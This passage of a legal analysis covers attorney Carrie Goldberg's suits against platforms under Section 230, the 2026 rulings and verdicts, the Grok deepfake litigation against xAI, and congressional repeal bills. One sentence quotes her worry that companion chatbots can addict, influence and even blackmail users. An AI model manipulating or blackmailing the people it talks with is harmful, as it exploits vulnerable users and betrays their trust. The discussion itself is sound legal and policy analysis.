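Goldberg told the subcommittee that she had defeated four motions to dismiss since December 2021. Two were in the Omegle case, and the third was in *Neville v. Snap*, in which families accuse Snap of designing Snapchat in ways that helped dealers sell children pills containing fentanyl. A Los Angeles judge let the case proceed in January 2024. The ruling goes further than *Lemmon v. Snap*, the speed-filter decision that A.M.'s lawyers had followed. The filter was dangerous whatever anyone posted, but a dealer has to communicate with a buyer, so Snap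 had a stronger argument in *Neville* that the harm came from users' messages.

The fourth was a shared and partial success. Thousands of families, school districts and states are suing Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in federal court in California for designing products that addict children. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers is handling the early stages of all these cases together. Goldberg has sat on the steering committee of plaintiffs' lawyers since 2022. She told Congress the case was about "addictive algorithms", but in November 2023 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 barred design claims over those algorithms and over endless feeds. The judge let the families pursue claims over other features, including weak age checks, poor parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account.

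The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in the suit over a video that Twitter, now X, had failed to remove. Its August 2025 ruling barred the trafficking claim but revived claims for negligence and for a defective system of reporting abuse, according to *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X* (Berg, 2025). A broken reporting tool is a fault in the company's own software, which it can fix without deciding what anyone may post.

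Goldberg told Hendrix that her rule is to identify the specific features that contributed to an injury. Her recent suit against Match Group, which owns Hinge and Tinder, follows that rule. She represents nine women who say that a man drugged and raped them after meeting them through the apps. By her account, Hinge told users who reported him that it had removed him, but he stayed for two more years. The women are suing over the algorithm that kept recommending him and the failure to warn them.

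### The 2026 verdicts and the Ninth Circuit's ruling

In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against Meta. Goldberg tried neither case. The Lanier Law Firm represented the Los Angeles plaintiff, a young woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury in her case found Meta and YouTube negligent. The chair of a Senate hearing put the award at $6 million, according to Lennett's transcript in *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA* (2026). Axios reported $3 million in *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026), which may leave out punitive damages.

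The state of New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta. The jury agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices, according to a news report quoted in *From the Courtroom to Congress* (Leary, 2026). The finding about false or misleading statements is easier to defend against Section 230, because Meta's statements about its own safety are information that Meta itself provided.

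The Los Angeles verdict is more vulnerable to a Section 230 challenge. Rachel Lanier told the senators that the evidence had included endless scrolling and feeds built to hold attention, and Gonzalez Rogers had barred design claims based on those features in the federal cases. *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* (Varona, 2026) reports that Meta asked the trial judge in June to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. This is the best argument against the whole product-design theory, because an endless feed with nothing in it would addict nobody. But a slot machine that never paid out would addict nobody either, and a jury can still consider what the machine's design adds to the lure of the money.

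Meta and TikTok had meanwhile appealed in the federal litigation. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reports more than 3,000 suits in that litigation, while The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reports 2,400. A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss normally cannot appeal until the case ends. An exception covers rights that a trial would itself destroy, such as a government official's immunity from being sued at all. Meta argued that Section 230 confers such a right because one of its clauses provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law.

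On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit disagreed. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for a unanimous panel that the clause only settles conflicts with state law, and that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit". In the opinion, available on FindLaw as *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, she cited an antitrust law that expressly grants immunity from suit, including from the burden of discovery, as evidence that Congress knows how to write such a provision when it wants one.

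The panel dismissed the appeals without deciding which design claims Section 230 bars. EPIC, which had supported the plaintiffs, acknowledged this in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The ruling is close to Goldberg and Ekeland's 2019 argument to the Supreme Court that Section 230 is an ordinary defense. It would not have prevented Herrick's dismissal, since judges can still dismiss a case on the complaint alone. But a platform that loses such a motion now has to go through discovery before it can appeal, unless the trial judge permits an early appeal.

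The EFF thinks the decision is a mistake for the same reason. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), published on the EFF's Deeplinks blog, argues that services without Meta's money will have to fight long cases that Section 230 should have ended, and will delete lawful posts to avoid them. A service that wins its motion to dismiss is no worse off, but one that should have won and didn't has to pay for the litigation that follows. There may be quite a few such services, given how much judges disagree about design claims.

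By contrast, Massachusetts's highest court heard Meta's early appeal in a suit over Instagram, then ruled against the company on the merits because the alleged harm came from the app's design and not from users' posts, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

### McCarthy v. Amazon

Goldberg has also lost a case against a company that is mainly a retailer. In *McCarthy v. Amazon*, she represents the families of two teenagers, aged 16 and 17, who died by suicide using a product Amazon had sold them. She sued Amazon for negligence as a seller, alleging that it knew how people were using the product, partly because members of Congress had written to ask about it. A federal judge in Washington state permanently dismissed the case in 2023.

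In her 2024 testimony, Goldberg blamed the Section 230 ruling on one sentence about user reviews in a 42-page complaint. None of her claims relied on that sentence, she wrote, yet the judge held that Section 230 protected Amazon even for deliberately concealing the danger. By her own summary, the complaint alleged that Amazon removed one-star reviews and suppressed parents' warnings. That helps explain the ruling, because deciding which reviews to take down is a publisher's decision on almost any reading of the law. Selling and delivering a product is not a publisher's decision, and the judge rejected that part of the case mainly on ordinary product-liability grounds, reasoning that a seller need not warn buyers of a danger they already know about.

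The appeal was pending in the Ninth Circuit when Goldberg testified. In 2026 she told Hendrix that her side had been "winning every motion to dismiss" against Amazon, which overlooks *McCarthy*. She was more candid about her record as a whole, saying that some of her strongest cases had failed, some weaker ones had gone through, and she could "never tell" whether a new case would survive.

### Who creates what an AI generates?

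In most of Goldberg's cases, a user had clearly written or filmed the harmful material, so she had to base her claims on something else the company had done. A generative AI model, however, produces the words or pictures itself. During the *Gonzalez* argument, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect a program that writes poetry, because it goes beyond selecting other people's content.

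In her 2024 testimony, Goldberg called it "obvious" that an AI's output is not third-party content, but predicted that companies would argue that a user's prompt had brought it about, an argument that relies on the but-for test. She pointed to the trial judge in *Doe v. Grindr*, who had extended Section 230 to an app's "functions, operations, and algorithms" because they help users to communicate. She warned that, on that reasoning, AI companies could expect protection for every harm they cause. The Ninth Circuit has since rejected the but-for test, which weakens the companies' argument in the western states.

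Senator Alex Padilla asked Goldberg about chatbots that play characters and form relationships with children. In *Questions for the Record from Senator Alex Padilla* (2025), she restated her position that "all speech generated by these bots is the product's own speech" and that their makers have no Section 230 protection.

This seems right for a chatbot conversation, since a user who types a few words about feeling lonely has not written the reply. Image editors are a harder case because someone who uploads a woman's photograph and asks the software to undress her has chosen both the victim and the wrong. A developer can argue that its model is a neutral tool, like any other photo editor. Courts often ask whether a company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and the user's instruction matters a good deal under that test. The best reply is that the statute counts anyone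 who creates or develops content even "in part" as a provider of it, and the model has to invent whatever the photograph does not show, which is the part that injures the woman.

Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, wrote in January that American courts had not settled the issue. A California federal court has since partly supported Goldberg's view in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over fraudulent advertisements made with Meta's AI tools. The court accepted that such an advertisement could plausibly be Meta's own creation, which Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, called unprecedented. But it was discussing text and images that the algorithm had selected with only "inspiration from the scammers" and that no prompt had explicitly requested, whereas people who ask for sexual images usually do so very explicitly. Katten's *Kattison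 Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, made no findings of fact and does not bind other judges.

### St. Clair v. xAI

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, works inside his social network X. In December 2025, X opened Grok's image generation to all its users. People soon began telling it to undress strangers, according to plaintiffs quoted in KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. xAI restricted the feature on January 8, 2026. Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, by one estimate cited in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

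Goldberg's firm, C.A. Goldberg, sued xAI in New York state court on January 15 on behalf of Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children. St. Clair alleges that Grok made sexualized pictures of her, including one altered from a photograph taken when she was 14, Newsday reported. Her claims include defective design and manufacture, failure to warn and deceptive practices, and Goldberg told Hendrix that they were "almost identical" to Herrick's. As in *Herrick*, Goldberg began by asking for an emergency order to stop the harm.

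The facts are better for Goldberg than those in Herrick's case. Herrick's former boyfriend wrote the profiles, whereas this complaint, as quoted by The Verge, argues that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation". Grok also posted the pictures from its own account. If a court agrees that xAI was a creator, Goldberg does not need to show that her design claims are separate from publishing, the point on which Herrick lost.

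xAI has fought first over where the case belongs. It moved the suit to federal court and brought its own suit against St. Clair in Texas, alleging that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. Part of its evidence was that she had used Grok to ask for the pictures' removal. In an affidavit, an employee of X called such requests acceptance of the terms, according to *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. Goldberg replied that St. Clair had had little choice while the images stayed online. That seems a strong answer, since a company could otherwise dictate terms to anyone it had injured simply by making its own product the place to complain.

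The New York court has not been sympathetic to St. Clair so far. In January the judge refused an immediate order against xAI, but told the company to explain why he should not grant one later and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). By July the court had decided to transfer the case and refused to pause the move while St. Clair asked the Second Circuit to intervene, Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported. In the Texas suit, St. Clair has accused xAI of "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). In August xAI asked the judge there to let its suit proceed, Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported. None of these reported rulings addressed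 Section 230.

Other lawyers have had more success with venue. Four people are bringing a proposed class action in San José over Grok's images, and xAI tried to move that case to Texas too. Eric Goldman, usually a critic of Goldberg, told KQED that the company's choice of court was "a form of judge shopping". In September a California federal judge refused to pause or move what appears to be the same case, Law360 reported in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

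### The First Amendment

Calling an AI's output the company's own speech gets Goldberg past Section 230, but it also lets the company raise a First Amendment defense. She told Hendrix that X was "claiming that its robot's output is free speech". In 2025 she had already told Padilla that she worried most about companion chatbots' power to addict, influence and even blackmail their users, and she called those workings design decisions, not speech. A federal judge in Florida was also doubtful about the defense. In May 2025, in a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, the judge declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

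The distinction between design and speech helps Goldberg less with Grok, because the picture itself causes the injury. She has to argue that the First Amendment does not protect this kind of picture. The law largely supports her on sexual images of children, and several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate photographs without consent. The law on fabricated images of adults is less settled, particularly when they show someone in a bikini rather than naked.

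Minnesota's new ban on AI "nudification" shows how hard such rules are to write. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping such abuse, but in *Judge: Losing Your First Amendment Rights Is No Longer “Irreparable”* (2026) he objects that the law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and that the ban applies even when the person pictured has consented. xAI sued to block the ban and lost its request for a preliminary order in September. The judge found no immediate, irreparable harm and left the constitutional question for later, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

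Virginia and Oregon have avoided much of this difficulty. On November 23, 2026, they filed the first state lawsuits over Grok against SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Both allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). A company's claims about its own safeguards are not user content, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The states will still have to identify statements specific enough to be false, which Goldberg could not do with Grindr's promise of a "safe and secure environment".

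## Her proposals to Congress, from rewriting the law to ending it

In December 2021, Goldberg proposed that Congress narrow Section 230 but still protect platforms from defamation suits over what their users post. In May 2024, she supported repealing the whole law. She now calls herself an "abolitionist", though she says she does not much object to the law as Congress wrote it.

### The Herrick Act Against Violence Online

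Goldberg attached her draft bill to *Testimony of Carrie Goldberg* (2021), her written statement to a House subcommittee. She named the bill the Herrick Act Against Violence Online, after her client. Her guiding principle was that a company hosting defamatory content "deserves 230" but one enabling crime does not.

Section 230 now covers "any information" that someone else provides. The draft would change "information" to "speech", which Goldberg hoped would lead judges to separate what users say from what companies do. A platform would also lose its protection if it:

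- purposefully promoted, solicited or facilitated material or activity that it knew, or had reason to believe, would violate federal criminal law;
- had actual notice of a specific item or activity and of its illegality under federal criminal law, but failed to remove it promptly, report it where necessary or keep the evidence for a year;
- left material up after learning that an American court had found it defamatory or unlawful in a final judgment;
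- designed or ran its service so as to avoid receiving notice.

Other exceptions would apply whatever the company knew. They cover product liability, wrongful death, cyberstalking, child sexual abuse and exploitation, terrorism and antitrust.

Goldberg said her ideas were closest to the recommendations that the Justice Department published in June 2020, after a symposium where she had made many of the same suggestions. Her clauses on purposeful facilitation, notice and court judgments closely follow the draft legislation that the department sent to Congress that September, but her exceptions for product liability and wrongful death go further.

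The weakest part of the draft is its definition of a content provider, the party that gets no protection. The definition includes anyone who solicits another person's speech, comments on it, receives payment for it or "algorithmically directs" it. Review sites solicit reviews, web hosts charge the people whose pages they carry, and search engines direct readers by algorithm. Read literally, the draft would expose all of them to defamation suits, which Goldberg said Section 230 should still block.

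### The four House bills

The subcommittee was considering four bills, and Goldberg assessed each by asking whether it would help her clients.

| Bill | When a platform would lose protection | Goldberg's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Rights Modernization Act | For targeted advertisements that discriminate | Good, but it should cover all paid content, and most of her clients suffer violence, not discrimination |
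| Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act | For large platforms' recommendations, in civil rights and international terrorism cases | "Almost unusable", and no help to her clients |
| Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act | When its algorithm directs a user to material that causes injury | Much better, but plaintiffs would have to prove too much about the company's state of mind |
| SAFE TECH Act | For paid speech and several kinds of serious harm | The most useful of the four |

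The change from "information" to "speech" came from the SAFE TECH Act, which would also have made Section 230 a defense that the platform has to prove, and let victims seek court orders to remove illegal material. Goldberg found a technical flaw in the bill's exception for claims under stalking laws. Only prosecutors can enforce New York's stalking law, so victims there have to sue for something else, such as negligence, and the exception would not help them. She wanted the exceptions to depend on what had happened, not on which law the victim used. None of the four bills passed.

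### Herrick's case under the draft

Two of Goldberg's clauses would almost certainly have let Herrick's suit proceed. The stalking exception covers any civil action over harm from conduct that would violate the federal cyberstalking law, which fits what his former boyfriend allegedly did. The product liability exception covers a platform's "own defects in its design, manufacture, or failures to warn", which were the basis of Herrick's main claims.

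The notice clause would probably have worked too, because Grindr had received complaints. The company could have argued that its automated replies did not show that anyone there knew the profiles were criminal, but a judge would have had trouble deciding that without evidence. The clause also requires reasonable steps to keep the material off the rest of the service, which matters when an impersonator keeps making new accounts.

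Other parts of the draft would have done little for Herrick. Profiles and messages are speech, so the change in wording would have helped only with his argument about location data. Ignoring complaints does not amount to purposefully facilitating a crime. He had a family court order against the man and, briefly, a temporary order against Grindr, but neither was a final judgment that the profiles were unlawful. In the summary of her proposals, Goldberg asked for a civil restraining order to be enough, but she did not write that into the bill.

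Herrick would still have had to show that Grindr's design caused his injuries. Goldberg did not discuss a drawback of the stalking exception, which is that it applies regardless of how the platform behaved. Herrick could have sued Scruff as well, even though Scruff removed the profiles and blocked the man. Scruff would have had a good defense to a negligence claim but would have had to pay lawyers to make it.

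### Notice in 2021 and knowledge in 2025

In 2021 Goldberg asked Congress to remove protection from platforms with "actual knowledge" of harmful conduct. In 2025 she opposed the STOP CSAM bill because it required actual knowledge. The two positions are compatible because knowledge was only one of several ways for a platform to lose its protection under her draft, so a victim who could not prove it could use another exception. The STOP CSAM bill made knowledge part of the claim itself, so that claim would fail without proof of it.

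In one of her 2021 examples, a man obtained sexual images of an 11-year-old girl, K.M., and took over her Instagram account. Instagram blocked the images when he tried to post them publicly, but not when he sent them to sixteen people by direct message. Under the draft's exception for child exploitation, K.M.'s lawyers could sue without first settling whether the company "knew" what its software had detected.

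The draft also denied protection to a service designed to avoid receiving notice, much as Goldberg later complained that companies avoid finding out what happens on their services. Eric Goldman's objection to a similar theory applies here. In his blog post *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*, he predicted that every plaintiff would allege that the company's reporting system was deficient and that a better one would have led it to act.

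Goldberg changed her mind about recklessness. In 2021 she wanted the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act to drop its tests of "knew or should have known" and "acted recklessly", because she thought defendants would abuse them. By 2025 she was offering the Senate a recklessness standard as a compromise.

### Support for a sunset

The 2024 proposal came from Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would have repealed Section 230 at the end of 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Witnesses Mixed on Proposed Section 230 Repeal* (2024). The sponsors wanted to force Congress and the interested parties to negotiate, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript of the hearing, so someone could support the bill without wanting the law to disappear. TechFreedom's *Letter to House Energy Commerce re Sunsetting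 Section 230* (2024) warned that influential companies might shape the new rules to burden their competitors, or just let the deadline pass.

Goldberg supported the sunset without reservation. She told the subcommittee that Section 230 was an experiment and that "we have reached the experiment's conclusion." She argued that judges were still applying reasoning from the era of text-only message boards to far more complex products. If Congress would not repeal the law, she wanted it to adopt most of the exceptions she had proposed in 2021 and to clarify that generative AI output is the platform's own content.

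Repeal would remove two protections that her draft had kept, for hosting users' defamatory statements and for taking down objectionable material in good faith. It would also bring back the extra legal risk of moderating, the problem that led Congress to pass the law. The video site Vimeo faced this risk under copyright law, which Section 230 does not cover. It employed moderators and spent more than a decade in litigation over whether they had seen infringing videos and left them up. Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar and former Google lawyer, described the case to the Senate Commerce Committee in *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2026). In her own testimony, Goldberg recounts the original problem but does not explain how repeal would avoid it.

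### Would repeal flood the courts?

Goldberg responds to the fear of mass litigation mainly by arguing that repeal would not make anyone liable. Plaintiffs would still have to plead a duty, a breach, an injury and a causal link. She also pointed out that companies rarely rely on Section 230 alone when they ask a judge to dismiss a case. Someone suing Twitter for negligence over a rude name would lose just as early without Section 230.

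A study that Keller cites partly supports this argument. Courts rejected the claims without needing Section 230 in 28% of the cases where platforms raised it, and it was the main basis for the ruling in 42%. Some of the claims in that 42% would have failed without Section 230, but the figures don't show how many, or how much later they would have failed.

An accusation is also a harder case than a rude name. Suppose a user writes that a named builder takes deposits and disappears. The website has no way of knowing whether that is true, and if it is false it may be defamatory. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization, argues in *Written Testimony of Nadine Farid Johnson* (2026) that without Section 230 platforms would almost certainly remove such accusations, including the true ones. Goldman argues in a paper quoted in Techdirt's *New Paper*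 (2019) that a service earns very little from any single post, so deleting it is cheaper than defending it. The First Amendment protects much of this speech, but courts are reluctant to decide constitutional questions on a motion to dismiss. Goldman argues in *Dear President Biden* (2021) that where the First Amendment would protect a post anyway, narrowing Section 230 only makes the same result more expensive.

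This seems to be the best argument against full repeal. It is much weaker against Goldberg's exceptions for stalking or defective design, which would not let the builder sue.

Her second answer is that suing is expensive. Injury lawyers usually get paid only if they win, so they avoid weak cases and small injuries. This restrains the kind of suit she brings, but not a rich plaintiff or someone who only sends a threatening letter. Keller's example is Veoh, a video site that faced copyright claims very similar to those against YouTube. Both companies won on nearly identical grounds, but YouTube could afford more than $100 million in legal fees, while Veoh went bankrupt. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick adds the example of the roommate-finding site that lost part of its Section 230 defense in *Roommates.com* and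 won the case after four more years of litigation.

Goldberg replies that responsible businesses carry liability insurance. Insurance would help with a sudden bill, but premiums would presumably rise with the risk, and Keller puts an early-stage startup's average total spending at $55,000 a month. The thousands of social media addiction suits are evidence against Goldberg's claim that there would be no "groundswell". But those suits are against some of the world's largest companies over alleged injuries to children, so they do not show that small forums would face the same thing.

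Her third answer relies on anti-SLAPP laws, which let defendants quickly end meritless suits over protected speech. Many of these laws require the plaintiff to show, before discovery, that they are likely to win, and to pay the defendant's legal fees if the case fails. Goldberg is right that the risk of a six-figure bill deters weak claims more than Section 230 does, since plaintiffs who lose under Section 230 do not usually pay the other side's fees. But only thirty-five states had an anti-SLAPP law in 2024, the laws vary, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply them. They would also do little for a website in the builder's case if he had plausible evidence that the accusation was false.

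Critics of repeal often raise the risk to Wikipedia, which Goldberg calls exaggerated. Wikipedia's operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, reported $274 million in assets in 2023 and has won cases in Romania and France, where Section 230 does not apply. The French case is an awkward example for her because, by her own account, Wikimedia won because it did not know that the content was unlawful. A rule protecting hosts that lack such knowledge is quite different from no special protection. Wikimedia is also much richer than most of the organizations that need the law. Keller's list of defendants includes libraries, universities, newspapers and bloggers.

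Goldberg is more persuasive about company size. Some of the most harmful sites are small, including sites built around revenge porn or faked nude images, so an exemption for small companies could protect them. She also quotes EPIC's observation that the internet survived when courts refused to apply Section 230 to home-rental sites, dangerous app features and broken promises to remove content. That is good evidence for narrowing the law but much weaker evidence for repealing it, because Section 230 still covered ordinary posts throughout those years.

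### Protection in return for reasonable care

Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has proposed something between Goldberg's two positions. In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), she and Benjamin Wittes suggested that platforms keep their protection only if they take reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of their services. Courts would look at a company's general practices, not at whether it missed a particular post.

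A reasonableness standard would distinguish Grindr from Scruff better than Goldberg's stalking exception does. Scruff could point to its prompt response, while Grindr would have to explain why dozens of complaints produced only automated replies. But reasonableness usually depends on evidence, so a careful company might have to go through discovery to prove that it was careful, losing the early dismissal that Goldman and Masnick value most. Congress could reduce that problem by listing steps that count as reasonable, though the list would soon go out of date.

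### The bills before Congress in 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) would repeal the law two years after enactment without replacing it. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced it on December 17, 2025, with Dick Durbin and eight other senators from both parties. Durbin renewed the call for repeal after the March 2026 verdicts against social media companies, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026). The bill remains in the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it. When a Medill News Service reporter asked about its chances in committee, Richard Blumenthal, one of its sponsors, said he would like to see a vote on the Kids Online Safety Act. Goldberg had praised that bill in 2024 but objected that only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce it, so an injured child still could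 not sue.

The U.S. Senate's *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025) is much narrower. John Curtis, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025, and it is in the same committee. It would require social media companies to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms do not cause foreseeable bodily injury or death. A company that failed to do so would lose its Section 230 protection, and victims could sue for damages.

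Few of Goldberg's best-known cases would qualify under the bill. Herrick's main injuries were fear and distress, which the bill does not cover. Omegle paired people at random, and the bill applies only to recommendations based on personal data. The boy in *Doe v. Grindr* would have a stronger claim, because he suffered physical harm and the bill's definition includes recommending "other users". The bill also exempts services with fewer than a million registered users, the kind of limit Goldberg criticized in 2021.

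Hendrix asked her about the bill in February 2026, and she called it "great" for clarifying whether software is a product, though "probably not the most essential thing". The word "product" appears in a heading, but the bill avoids that question by creating a new duty of care. Hendrix also raised an objection from Masnick and other critics that companies could still rely on the First Amendment even if Section 230 were changed in this way. Keller similarly argues that Congress may not get around the First Amendment by regulating how algorithms amplify lawful speech.

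A third bill, from Durbin and Josh Hawley, has better prospects than either. Apparently the latest form of STOP CSAM, it would let victims of child exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Goldberg had offered the recklessness standard as a compromise. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators have added the bill to a package of amendments to the annual defense bill. Durbin, who retires in January, urged Congress in mid-November to pass the defense bill before the session ends.

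### "Abolitionist" and "reform through litigation"

Goldberg told Hendrix she had "always kind of been a Section 230 abolitionist". Minutes later she said she favored "reform through litigation" and did not "particularly hate Section 230 as it's written". She believes the law should apply to defamation and other claims about speech, but not to a company's decisions about its product.

Taken literally, these statements conflict, because someone who accepts the law's use in defamation cases does not want to abolish it. In her 2024 testimony, she likewise supports full repeal but repeats that hosting defamatory content "deserves 230". On the most sympathetic reading, she wants to undo judges' interpretation of the law and would accept either a narrower statute or better rulings. Her 2021 draft fits that reading, as do her lawsuits, in which she asks courts to apply the existing text more strictly.

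The two approaches work well together as tactics. Victories in court show legislators that some claims can proceed without shutting down the internet, and the threat of repeal gives companies a reason to accept a compromise. Goldberg also has a practical reason not to rely on judges alone, since their rulings are still hard to predict. But a sunset is a risky way to get a narrower law, because if Congress passed the sunset and then failed to agree on a replacement, small websites would lose the protection against defamation suits that Goldberg thinks they should have.
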